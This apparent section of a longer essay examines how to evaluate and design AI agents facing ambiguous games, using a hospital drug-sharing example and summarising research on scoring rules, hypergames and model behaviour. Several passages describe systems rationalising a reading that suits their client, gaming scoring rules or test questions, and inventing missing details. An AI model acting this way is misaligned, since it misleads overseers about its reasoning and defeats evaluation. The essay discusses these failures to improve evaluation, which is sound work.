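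Asking for the reading first therefore helps, but a system that already intends to keep the drug can plan ahead and answer "Deadlock". Evaluators can make this harder by asking for the reading before the system learns which hospital it represents.

They can also swap the roles and check whether the reading stays the same. Suppose Hospital A has plenty of the drug and Hospital B has run out. A system acting for A says the doses wouldn't survive the journey. If the same system acts for B, it should still say so, because the journey hasn't changed. If it now says the doses would survive and A ought to share, it is probably fitting its reading to its client's interests.

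Some changes will be random, so evaluators should compare the result with how often the reading changes when they simply repeat the question.

A system that always classifies the situation as Deadlock would pass the swap test. To catch it, evaluators need cases where Deadlock is indefensible, such as one where a refrigerated van is available and both hospitals would clearly gain from a joint stock. Even with such cases, the reading a system states may not be what led to its choice, a caution Xie and colleagues raise about models' stated reasons in general.

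### Predicting how the judges will divide

Evaluators can also test whether a system's readings split the same way as the judges'. They might ask the system for its reading many times, or ask it to estimate what share of judges would choose each game. In the hospital case, a perfect match is 50 percent Prisoner's Dilemma, 30 percent Stag Hunt and 20 percent Deadlock.

Suppose System V's shares are 80, 10 and 10 percent, and System W's are 60, 40 and 0 percent. A common way to compare such shares is cross-entropy, which multiplies the judges' share for each reading by the logarithm of the system's share, adds the results and reverses the sign. For System V this is

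−(0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.3 ln 0.1 + 0.2 ln 0.1) = 1.26

A lower cross-entropy is better, but even a system that matches the judges' split exactly scores 1.03, because the judges disagree. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) points out that this minimum varies between datasets. System W's cross-entropy is infinite because it assigned zero probability to a reading that two judges chose.

Manhattan distance just adds up the differences between the shares:

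System V: 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6

System W: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4

Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the readings are. If each pairwise comparison on which two games differ counts as one step, the Prisoner's Dilemma is one step from each of the other two games, which are two steps from each other. Matching the judges requires moving 30 percent of System V's readings by one step, for a distance of 0.3. For System W, it requires moving 10 percent by one step and 10 percent by two, which also comes to 0.3.

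| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Deadlock | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges** | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| **System V** | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.26 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **System W** | 60% | 40% | 0% | Infinite | 0.4 | 0.3 |

System V is better by cross-entropy, System W is better by Manhattan distance, and they tie by Wasserstein distance. Evaluators should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

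### What the 2025 contest found

Learning with Disagreements is a series of contests to build systems that predict how annotators will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third contest, which 15 teams entered. The organizers scored predictions by Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. These replaced cross-entropy, which earlier work had found could behave counterintuitively. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another.

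Predicting disagreement was difficult. For irony, the best team's estimate of the share of annotators who would call a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 for a baseline that always gave the most common answer from the training data. When teams had to predict each annotator's label, the lowest error rate was 29 percent, compared with 32 percent for the baseline.

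The three best teams overall first predicted each annotator's labels and then combined the predictions. The second-placed team (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) did this by showing a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The winning team also found such examples very helpful, while demographic information made almost no difference. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) tried having a model produce many answers and then selecting the best, which works well in mathematics but did not work well for disagreement.

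These results suggest that a system could predict a judge's reading of a game better from the judge's earlier readings than from their age or nationality. But every annotator in the contest's test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't test whether systems can make predictions about new annotators.

Measures of this kind can reveal differences that ordinary accuracy doesn't show. Two of Pastor and Oostdijk's models scored almost the same against the majority label, at 0.671 and 0.675 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the second model's probabilities were closer to the annotators' votes, and its calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.114 for the first. When a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 0.6 that there is an unstated argument, about three in five annotators see one.

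A system can also score well on these measures without distinguishing between cases. Pastor and Oostdijk note that a model can look accurate on contested items by predicting close to 50 percent for everything. A system that gave the same 50, 30 and 20 percent split for every situation would match the judges perfectly in the hospital case. But its Manhattan distance would be 1.0 in a case that all the judges called a Prisoner's Dilemma, so evaluators can catch it by including cases on which people agree.

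They also need many judges. Even a system that reported the exact population shares would have an average Manhattan distance of about 0.33 from a random panel of ten, because small panels vary by chance. With 100 judges, the distance would be about 0.11.

### Matching opinion and acting well

A system can match the proportions of the judges' readings perfectly and still act badly. Suppose it picks a reading at random in those proportions and then acts on it. If it follows joint welfare, it will share 80 percent of the time and keep 20 percent. Its average credit by share of judges is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, below the 0.8 it would get by always sharing. A hospital wouldn't want its agent to keep the drug one night in five just because two judges in ten say Deadlock.

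The judges can also be wrong. *Pain Management in Older Adults* scored a script concordance test against the answers of 13 geriatricians, and notes that the scores measure agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard. A system that correctly worked out that the doses would spoil might answer Deadlock every time and match the panel poorly.

It is better to ask the system separately what it thinks, what it would do and what it expects the judges to say. A purchasing agent that can predict disagreement is useful even if it doesn't act on every reading, because it can warn the hospital that a decision will be controversial.

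### Cooperating too much or too little

Evaluators can also measure a system's general tendency to cooperate and ask how strong a tendency each task can tolerate. In a test of ability, having more of it never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a different model for tendencies, in which the probability of success is

A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

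Here θ is the strength of the system's tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the acceptable range for a task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1, a controls how quickly success falls near the limits, and A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the range. For a range from −2 to +1 and a = 1.95, a system succeeds about 55 percent of the time at either limit and 14 percent of the time one level beyond it.

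*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) applies this approach to 28 tendencies. Its scale for cooperativeness runs from −3, for a system that refuses to collaborate even when its survival depends on it, to +3, for one that helps a partner almost regardless of the consequences. In one example, a system has to finish its own batch of 50 files efficiently. It can process 10 files to avoid any partnership, exactly 50, or 90 to clear a partner's queue and risk delaying its own work. Processing 50 is correct, and the acceptable range on the scale is −2 to +1, so a system can fail by cooperating too little or too much.

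The battery contains 8,376 questions written by GPT-4o, including 420 on cooperativeness. Unlike the example with the files, each question tests only one side, so evaluators need some questions to detect too little cooperation and others to detect too much. GPT-5.1 then estimated the acceptable range for each question without seeing the intended one. It gave the intended range for 62 percent of the cooperativeness questions and came within one level at both ends for 97 percent. Across all 28 tendencies, the figures were 31 and 83 percent. Romero and colleagues stress that this comparison tests only whether the battery is consistent, because there is no ground truth for the right range.

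The battery doesn't resolve contested games, because each question specifies the goal and the consequences. But evaluators could use the same idea by writing two versions of the hospital case, one in which the doses travel safely and both hospitals gain from sharing, and one in which the journey ruins the doses. To pass, a system has to share in the first version and keep its reserve in the second. A system that cooperates too readily will share in both, and one that cooperates too little will keep its reserve in both.

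### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on whether evaluators want to rank systems, find failures or train a system. It also depends on how many judges they can recruit. For high-stakes medical tests, Lubarsky and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends at least 15 experts and found that scores became much less reliable with fewer than ten. No comparable research exists for games, so the other entries on judges in this table are rough guesses:

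| Rule | What it rewards | How a system could game it | Judges needed | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common reading | Agreeing with the largest group | Learn the standard answer | A few, if one reading is far ahead | Ranking on fairly clear cases |
| Drop contested cases | Handling clear cases well | Behave well only when the answer is obvious | Enough to notice disagreement | Ranking on basic skills |
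| Share of judges | Choosing the popular action | Always share, if sharing is usually popular | At least 15 | Ranking on contested cases |
| Acceptance threshold | Avoiding actions with little support | Do whatever it likes when several actions pass | Many, if a reading is near the threshold | Finding clear failures |
| Separate scores | Doing well in each game | Do well only in the game that buyers look at | Enough to find the main readings | Finding failures |
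| Worst score, by size of loss | Avoiding serious mistakes | Always take the cautious option | Enough to include serious minority views | Finding dangerous failures |
| Conditional scoring | Acting on a defensible reading | Choose a convenient reading | Several for each reading | Finding faulty reasoning |
| Distribution matching | Predicting the judges | Give the same spread every time | About 100 | Training a system to predict disagreement |
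| Acceptable ranges | Cooperating neither too much nor too little | Learn to recognize test questions | A few, if the facts settle the answer | Ranking tendencies and training |

Evaluators who publish each judge's reading and each system's choice can change the scoring rule later. Switching to conditional scoring also requires the system's stated reading and the judges' ratings of it.

Training is riskier than testing because the system will adapt to whatever earns credit. One team in the 2025 contest trained its model to reduce Manhattan distance directly and tied for first place on irony, which was sensible in a contest about predicting annotators. But a purchasing agent trained with credit based on the share of judges who agree with it could learn that sharing is usually popular and stop checking whether the doses will survive. With conditional scoring, it could learn to find a respectable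 excuse for what it would have done anyway. Paired versions of a case are safer for training, because the system can't do well on both without taking the facts into account.

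## What should an agent do when it cannot tell which game it is in?

Hospital A's purchasing agent can't wait for ten judges' readings, because it has to decide tonight whether to share the drug or keep it. Disagreement between the hospitals also affects what they do, unlike disagreement among outside judges, because each hospital acts on its own view of the game. If those views differ, the result may surprise them both.

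### Two hospitals with different pictures

In 1977 Peter Bennett proposed modeling such situations as hypergames, in which each player acts on their own view of the game. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) explain in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* that these views can differ on who the players are, what they can do, or how they rank the outcomes.

Suppose Hospital A sees a Stag Hunt and Hospital B sees a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, and each assumes that the other sees the same game. B keeps its reserve, because keeping is dominant in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A should share if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to share. A believes that B also likes mutual sharing best, so it has good reason to expect B to share. It therefore shares and gets 0, while B gets 5.

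Each hospital then misreads the other's move. A thinks they are in a Stag Hunt, where a hospital would keep only if it doubted that the other would share, so A concludes that B didn't trust it. B thinks they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where keeping is better whatever the other hospital does, so B concludes that A is generous, careless or hoping for a favor later.

The next night A might try to reassure B by sharing first, where B can see it. That would work if B had Stag Hunt preferences, but B wasn't keeping out of distrust, so B keeps again. Eventually A gives up and keeps too. B had expected A to keep from the start, and A thinks B still distrusts it. From then on both keep every night, and neither sees anything that would make it question which game it thinks they are in.

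Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, calls an outcome like this a strong hypergame equilibrium because it is a Nash equilibrium in the game as each player sees it. The first night's outcome was only a weak hypergame equilibrium. A and B each made a choice that belonged to an equilibrium of their own game, but the two equilibria were different.

*Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025), which applies hypergames to the negotiation game Diplomacy, judges a player's rationality by the player's own view of the game. By that test, A's decision to share on the first night was rational. But A could still be at fault for holding its view, for example if it had ignored months of reports that B turns callers away.

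If somebody told A what B really wants, A would keep. A would then get 1 instead of 0, but B would get 1 instead of 5, so the total would fall from 5 to 2. Correcting a mistake about the game can therefore make the joint result worse.

*Hypergame Analysis in Multiagent Environments* (Chaib-draa, 2001) describes two companies that would each prefer to coexist peacefully, but each thinks the other would rather attack, so both attack. Plous saw the same pattern in the arms race. If a third party they both trust tells them the truth, they can coexist. But if only one company believes the third party, it stops attacking while the other continues, and the company that stopped gets its worst outcome. Chaib-draa therefore suggests that a player should accept such a correction only with an assurance that the other side also understands the situation correctly. An AI adviser that corrects only its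 own client's view of the game could leave the client worse off.

### Players who know that they don't know

In the hospital hypergame, neither side suspects that the other sees a different game. In John Harsanyi's games of incomplete information, from the late 1960s, the players do suspect this. Each player has a type, which can include what the player wants. Players know their own type and how likely each type is, but not the other player's type.

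Suppose each hospital has Stag Hunt preferences with probability q and Prisoner's Dilemma preferences otherwise, independently of the other. Hospitals with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences always keep. If all those with Stag Hunt preferences share, each expects the other to share with probability q, so sharing makes sense for them only if q is at least one in three. At q = 0.3, two hospitals will both keep even if both would prefer a joint stock. Above one in three, hospitals with Stag Hunt preferences can share, but they might not, because everyone keeping is still an equilibrium.

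*Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) distinguishes players in Harsanyi's games, who "know that they do not know," from misinformed players, who are unaware that they don't know. An agent that knows it lacks information can hedge, ask questions or collect evidence, while a misinformed agent sees no reason to.

Harsanyi's approach seems the better model for how an AI agent should think, as long as the agent can list the possibilities. But an agent that has never thought of sending the drug by courier can't assign a probability to the other hospital doing so. Hypergames can represent this kind of unawareness. Harsanyi's standard model also assumes that the players agree on how common each type is. *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (2025) describes a more general but less common version that drops this assumption, so A could think cooperative hospitals are common while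 B thinks they are rare.

Researchers first used hypergames to analyze past conflicts. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 44 more recent studies that could apply to artificial agents, in areas such as cybersecurity and robotics, and found that working systems often simplify the theory. Trencsenyi has also built software that takes a game and a surprising outcome and searches for ways each player might have understood the game that would make their choice reasonable. One test case is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the hospitals', in which both players cooperate.

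Hospital A's agent could run such a search after the first night. It would find that B might have kept out of distrust in a Stag Hunt, or because the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which reassurance is useless. The search can't show which explanation is true, but it might stop A from settling on the first one it thought of.

### Choosing with several readings in mind

Suppose that A's agent gives the Prisoner's Dilemma a probability of 0.5, Chicken 0.2 and the Stag Hunt 0.3. It also thinks that B will share with probability 0.6, whichever game this is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, sharing gives A an expected 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, and keeping gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same calculation for the other games gives:

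| Reading | Probability | A's expected payoff from sharing | A's expected payoff from keeping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | Keep, by 1.6 |
| Chicken | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | Keep, by 0.8 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | Share, by 0.8 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 2.24 | 2.96 | Keep, by 0.72 |

An agent that maximizes its expected payoff will therefore keep. If the probability of Chicken stays at 0.2, sharing becomes better only when the probability of the Stag Hunt is above 0.6.

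Another rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse a choice does than the best choice for the true game. A's largest regret is 1.6 if it shares (in the Prisoner's Dilemma) and 0.8 if it keeps (in the Stag Hunt), so A also keeps under this rule.

But B knows what it wants, so it is odd to assume that B is equally likely to share in all three games. Suppose instead that B shares with probability 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.5 in Chicken and 0.9 in the Stag Hunt:

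| Reading | Probability | A's expected payoff from sharing | A's expected payoff from keeping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | Keep, by 1.1 |
| Chicken | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Keep, by 0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.8 | Share, by 1.7 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 1.90 | 2.04 | Keep, by 0.14 |

The rules now lead to different choices. The expected payoff is still higher for keeping, but its largest regret is 1.7, compared with 1.1 for sharing, so an agent that minimizes its largest regret will share.

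The expected payoffs are a weak guide here if the probabilities are guesses, because shifting just 0.05 of probability from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt makes the expected payoffs equal. The regret rule doesn't need those probabilities, but it therefore gives a far-fetched reading as much influence as a likely one.

An agent that follows joint welfare can share without working out which of the three games it is in. It only needs to worry about Deadlock.

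### Do payoffs in different games share a scale?

Both rules compare what A could lose in a Prisoner's Dilemma with what it could lose in a Stag Hunt, which makes sense only if a unit of payoff means the same in both. The hospital tables all use the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 5 for convenience. Multiplying every payoff in the Stag Hunt by ten would leave the best replies unchanged, so the game would still be a Stag Hunt.

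Multiplying the Stag Hunt payoffs could change A's decision, though. In the first of the two tables above, if those payoffs more than double, A's largest regret comes from keeping, and the regret rule favors sharing. If they more than quadruple, sharing also has the higher expected payoff. A can't determine the right multiple from the ranking that defines a Stag Hunt.

When the readings differ only about facts, A can often find a common unit, such as the number of patients who complete their treatment. One pharmacist may see a Stag Hunt because she expects a joint stock to save many patients, while another may see a Prisoner's Dilemma because he expects it to save few. The tables should then show higher stakes in the Stag Hunt.

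Losses are harder to compare in a common unit when the readings differ about values. Suppose one reading counts only Hospital A's patients and another also counts the small clinic's. Even if Hospital A knows how many patients each choice would help, it still has to decide how a loss under the first reading compares with a loss under the second.

Philosophers have the same problem when they are uncertain which moral theory is right, which they call moral uncertainty. One theory might rate an action by the happiness it produces, and another by whether it breaks a promise. To average the two ratings, someone has to decide how much happiness would offset one broken promise, and neither theory gives the answer.

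One proposal is to rescale the payoffs so that each reading has the same range or spread of values. The hospital tables already have the same range and spread, so the agent would still choose to keep, by 0.72. Rescaling treats the readings equally in one sense, but it ignores the possibility that much more is at stake under one of them. But without some limit on the scale, a very unlikely reading with enormous payoffs could determine every decision.

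Another proposal is to act on the most probable theory and ignore the rest, which requires no comparison. A's most probable theory is the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it would keep. But suppose A's agent splits the Prisoner's Dilemma into two versions, one in which taking turns would be better than always sharing and one in which it wouldn't, and gives each a probability of 0.25. The Stag Hunt, at 0.3, is now the most probable theory, so A would share, although the agent's opinion of the hospitals hasn't changed.

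### Asking before acting

The agent may be able to avoid some of these problems by finding out more. If A learned which game it was in before choosing, and B still shared with probability 0.6, A would keep in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken and share in the Stag Hunt. Its expected payoff would be

0.5 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 3.20

compared with 2.96 if it keeps without asking. The information is therefore worth 0.24, and A should ask if the delay and trouble cost less than that.

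A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the agent does. A should ask whether the hospitals would rather both share than take without giving, because a yes would point to a Stag Hunt, and A would then share instead of keeping. Asking whether they would rather give the drug away for nothing than have both keep would separate Chicken from the other two games, but A would keep whatever the answer was.

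A could ask B whether it will share. If B's answer reveals nothing about the game, even an honest answer is useless to A, because keeping has the higher expected payoff whatever B does. With the second set of probabilities, B's answer is also evidence about the game, and an honest answer would be worth 0.24. If B said yes, the Stag Hunt would become the most likely reading.

B has a reason to say yes in any case, because in all three games B does better if A shares, whatever B does. A therefore learns little from a promise alone, and it would be better to check whether B has already packed the doses.

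### Changing the game

A can also propose terms, such as exchanging reserves through the courier described earlier, who returns the drugs unless both hospitals send theirs. If B accepts, both get the payoff for mutual sharing, which averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 for A. If B refuses and both then keep, A averages 0.8. With the first set of probabilities, making the offer is better than keeping if the chance that B accepts is above 77 percent. With the second set, 44 percent is enough, because A is less likely to get B's drug without giving up its own.

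A refusal would also be informative, because in all three games the hospitals would rather both share than both keep. If B refuses, it may be in Deadlock, distrust the courier, or hope that A will share anyway.

When no such agreement is possible, A could share a little at a time. If the payoffs are proportional to the amount of the drug, and A gives a tenth of its reserve while the other hospital keeps its own, A loses 0.1 in the Stag Hunt instead of 1. A can then wait to see whether B sends a tenth of its own reserve. This turns one decision into a repeated game, in which B has a reason to build trust even if it has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. B may still stop before the last step, so A shouldn't leave most of the drug until then.

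Small steps don't always work. In the version of the hospital case that led to Chicken, neither reserve held a full course of treatment, so a tenth of one would be useless. A can't recover a dose once a patient has received it, but keeping the drug overnight is also irreversible for a patient who needs treatment tonight.

The agent can also refer the decision to the people it works for. This makes most sense for questions of value, such as whether the clinic's losses should count, since the hospital, not the agent, is responsible for that decision. It makes less sense for facts the agent could look up, or for B's preferences, which A's managers may not know either. If the person in charge is asleep, the agent still has to decide how to act until morning.

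An agent can avoid responsibility by asking questions. If it asks "How would you like me to proceed?", it hands the whole problem back to the hospital. It would do better to say that it plans to keep the drug because it doubts that B will share, and to ask whether anyone knows of an agreement that would change that plan. If no plausible answer would change the plan, the agent should act and report what it did.

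### Can language models recognize the game?

An agent can use these methods only if it can work out which games are possible. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to translate written descriptions into formal games. The system translated all 112 descriptions in one test set correctly, 102 of them on the first attempt. About half of the descriptions gave no payoff numbers.

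Almost all of these texts described one of five classic games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, and most were written by a language model that had been told which game to describe. Like the stories in GT-HarmBench, they test whether a system can recover a game that a writer put into the text. Deng and colleagues also accepted any payoffs that fit the description, because a description without numbers fits a family of games. That is a sensible way to test translation, but an agent may need to know how large the payoffs are to choose well.

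An agent that can name a game may also fail to use what the name implies about the other player. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four open-weight models play all 144 games in the classification described earlier, with every payoff visible. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could identify which option the model's own payoffs favored, but did no better than chance for the other player's payoffs.

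This may help explain why three of the models coordinated poorly. In the 18 games with two equilibria, they reached one in only 17 to 33 percent of pairings, compared with 44 to 56 percent for GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before answering, and 47 to 53 percent for people. A player who ignores the other side's payoffs can't tell a Prisoner's Dilemma from a game in which only one player ranks the outcomes that way. But simple classifiers can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, and these open models are far from the strongest now available.

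### How the story changes the choice

The story around a game can change how a model plays, even when the payoffs stay the same. In an experiment published in 2024, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari gave three models the same games framed as business meetings, conversations between friends, and other settings. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the results from the published charts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in 300 business meetings but cooperated in 296 of 300 conversations between friends. In the Stag Hunt, the number of times it cooperated changed much less, from 245 to 299.

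The problem has not disappeared since GPT-4. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) described each of seven economic tasks in many ways without changing the payoffs. They predicted a model's choices under one description from its choices under others, and these predictions were often worse than predictions based on that description itself. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was more consistent than the others, most of which were small.

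Responding to the story around a game isn't necessarily a mistake. If the story describes the players as friends, for example, they usually care about each other and will meet again. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports experiments in which models were told how similar the other player was to them. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma models cooperated nearly all the time once the stated similarity reached 10 to 30 percent, while a GPT model's behavior did not change. Cooperating because the other player is similar isn't necessarily a mistake either, since if two players reason alike, each has some reason to expect the other to make the same choice.

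A model's choice is harder to defend if it changes when researchers multiply all the payoffs by the same number, since the new numbers give the model no new information about the other player. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports this behavior in five widely used commercial models. Such an agent might share or keep a hospital's stock depending on whether the hospital records it in grams or milligrams.

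### Do models act on what they believe?

Even an agent that understands its situation correctly must still use that understanding to choose an action. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated games against an opponent who chose between two options with fixed probabilities. The models could see the payoffs and the opponent's earlier moves. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate the opponent's probabilities from each model's internal activity, and treated these estimates as the model's beliefs.

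In about 95 percent of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to its beliefs than it did with its actual choices. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Playing the best reply to its beliefs would have gained it 96 percent of the remainder.

A classifier may find information that the model never uses, so calling that information a belief may go too far. Sobotka and colleagues also asked the models to state their beliefs in words, and they found a similar gap. Putting the beliefs into the prompt did not reliably help. Part of the problem was that the models tended to choose the option labeled A, whatever it stood for.

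In another test, the models had to infer from the opponent's moves which of two payoff tables the opponent had, and their accuracy was sometimes near chance. Hospital A has a similar task when it tries to learn what B wants.

The gap between belief and action is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two options but returned in games with three. Evaluators who score a system against its own stated view of the game should therefore expect some systems to name a reasonable game and then play it badly.

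### Do models ask?

Many language models guess when they should ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites research in which agents invented missing details instead of requesting them. Telling models to ask may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask did so about every query or asked questions too vague to get the missing information.

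It also matters when an agent gets the missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at different points in the work. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78 percent of tasks, almost as many as agents that knew it from the start (80 percent). Agents that learned it 70 percent of the way through did no better than those that never learned it (39 and 40 percent).

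When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude asked their first question about halfway through, which is too late when the goal is unclear. Similarly, a purchasing agent would be asking too late if it asked what the hospital wanted after the courier had left.

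*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. When instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents asked for clarification in 27 percent of runs with one harness and 9 to 11 percent with the other three, so a developer's choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model.

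Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions. To estimate the benefit of asking, they took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average on the fully specified task. When the goal was missing, this raised the estimated success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. When a rule about permitted actions was missing, agents finished the task 77.5 percent of the time but never fully succeeded, because they always broke the rule. They also rarely asked questions, so the estimated success rate with answers was only 3.2 percent.

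It would be unfair to blame an agent for every rule that nobody told it about. An agent can tell when it doesn't know the goal, but it may not notice when it doesn't know about a rule. If Hospital A has promised its spare doses to the small clinic, it should say so in the agent's instructions instead of relying on the agent to ask.
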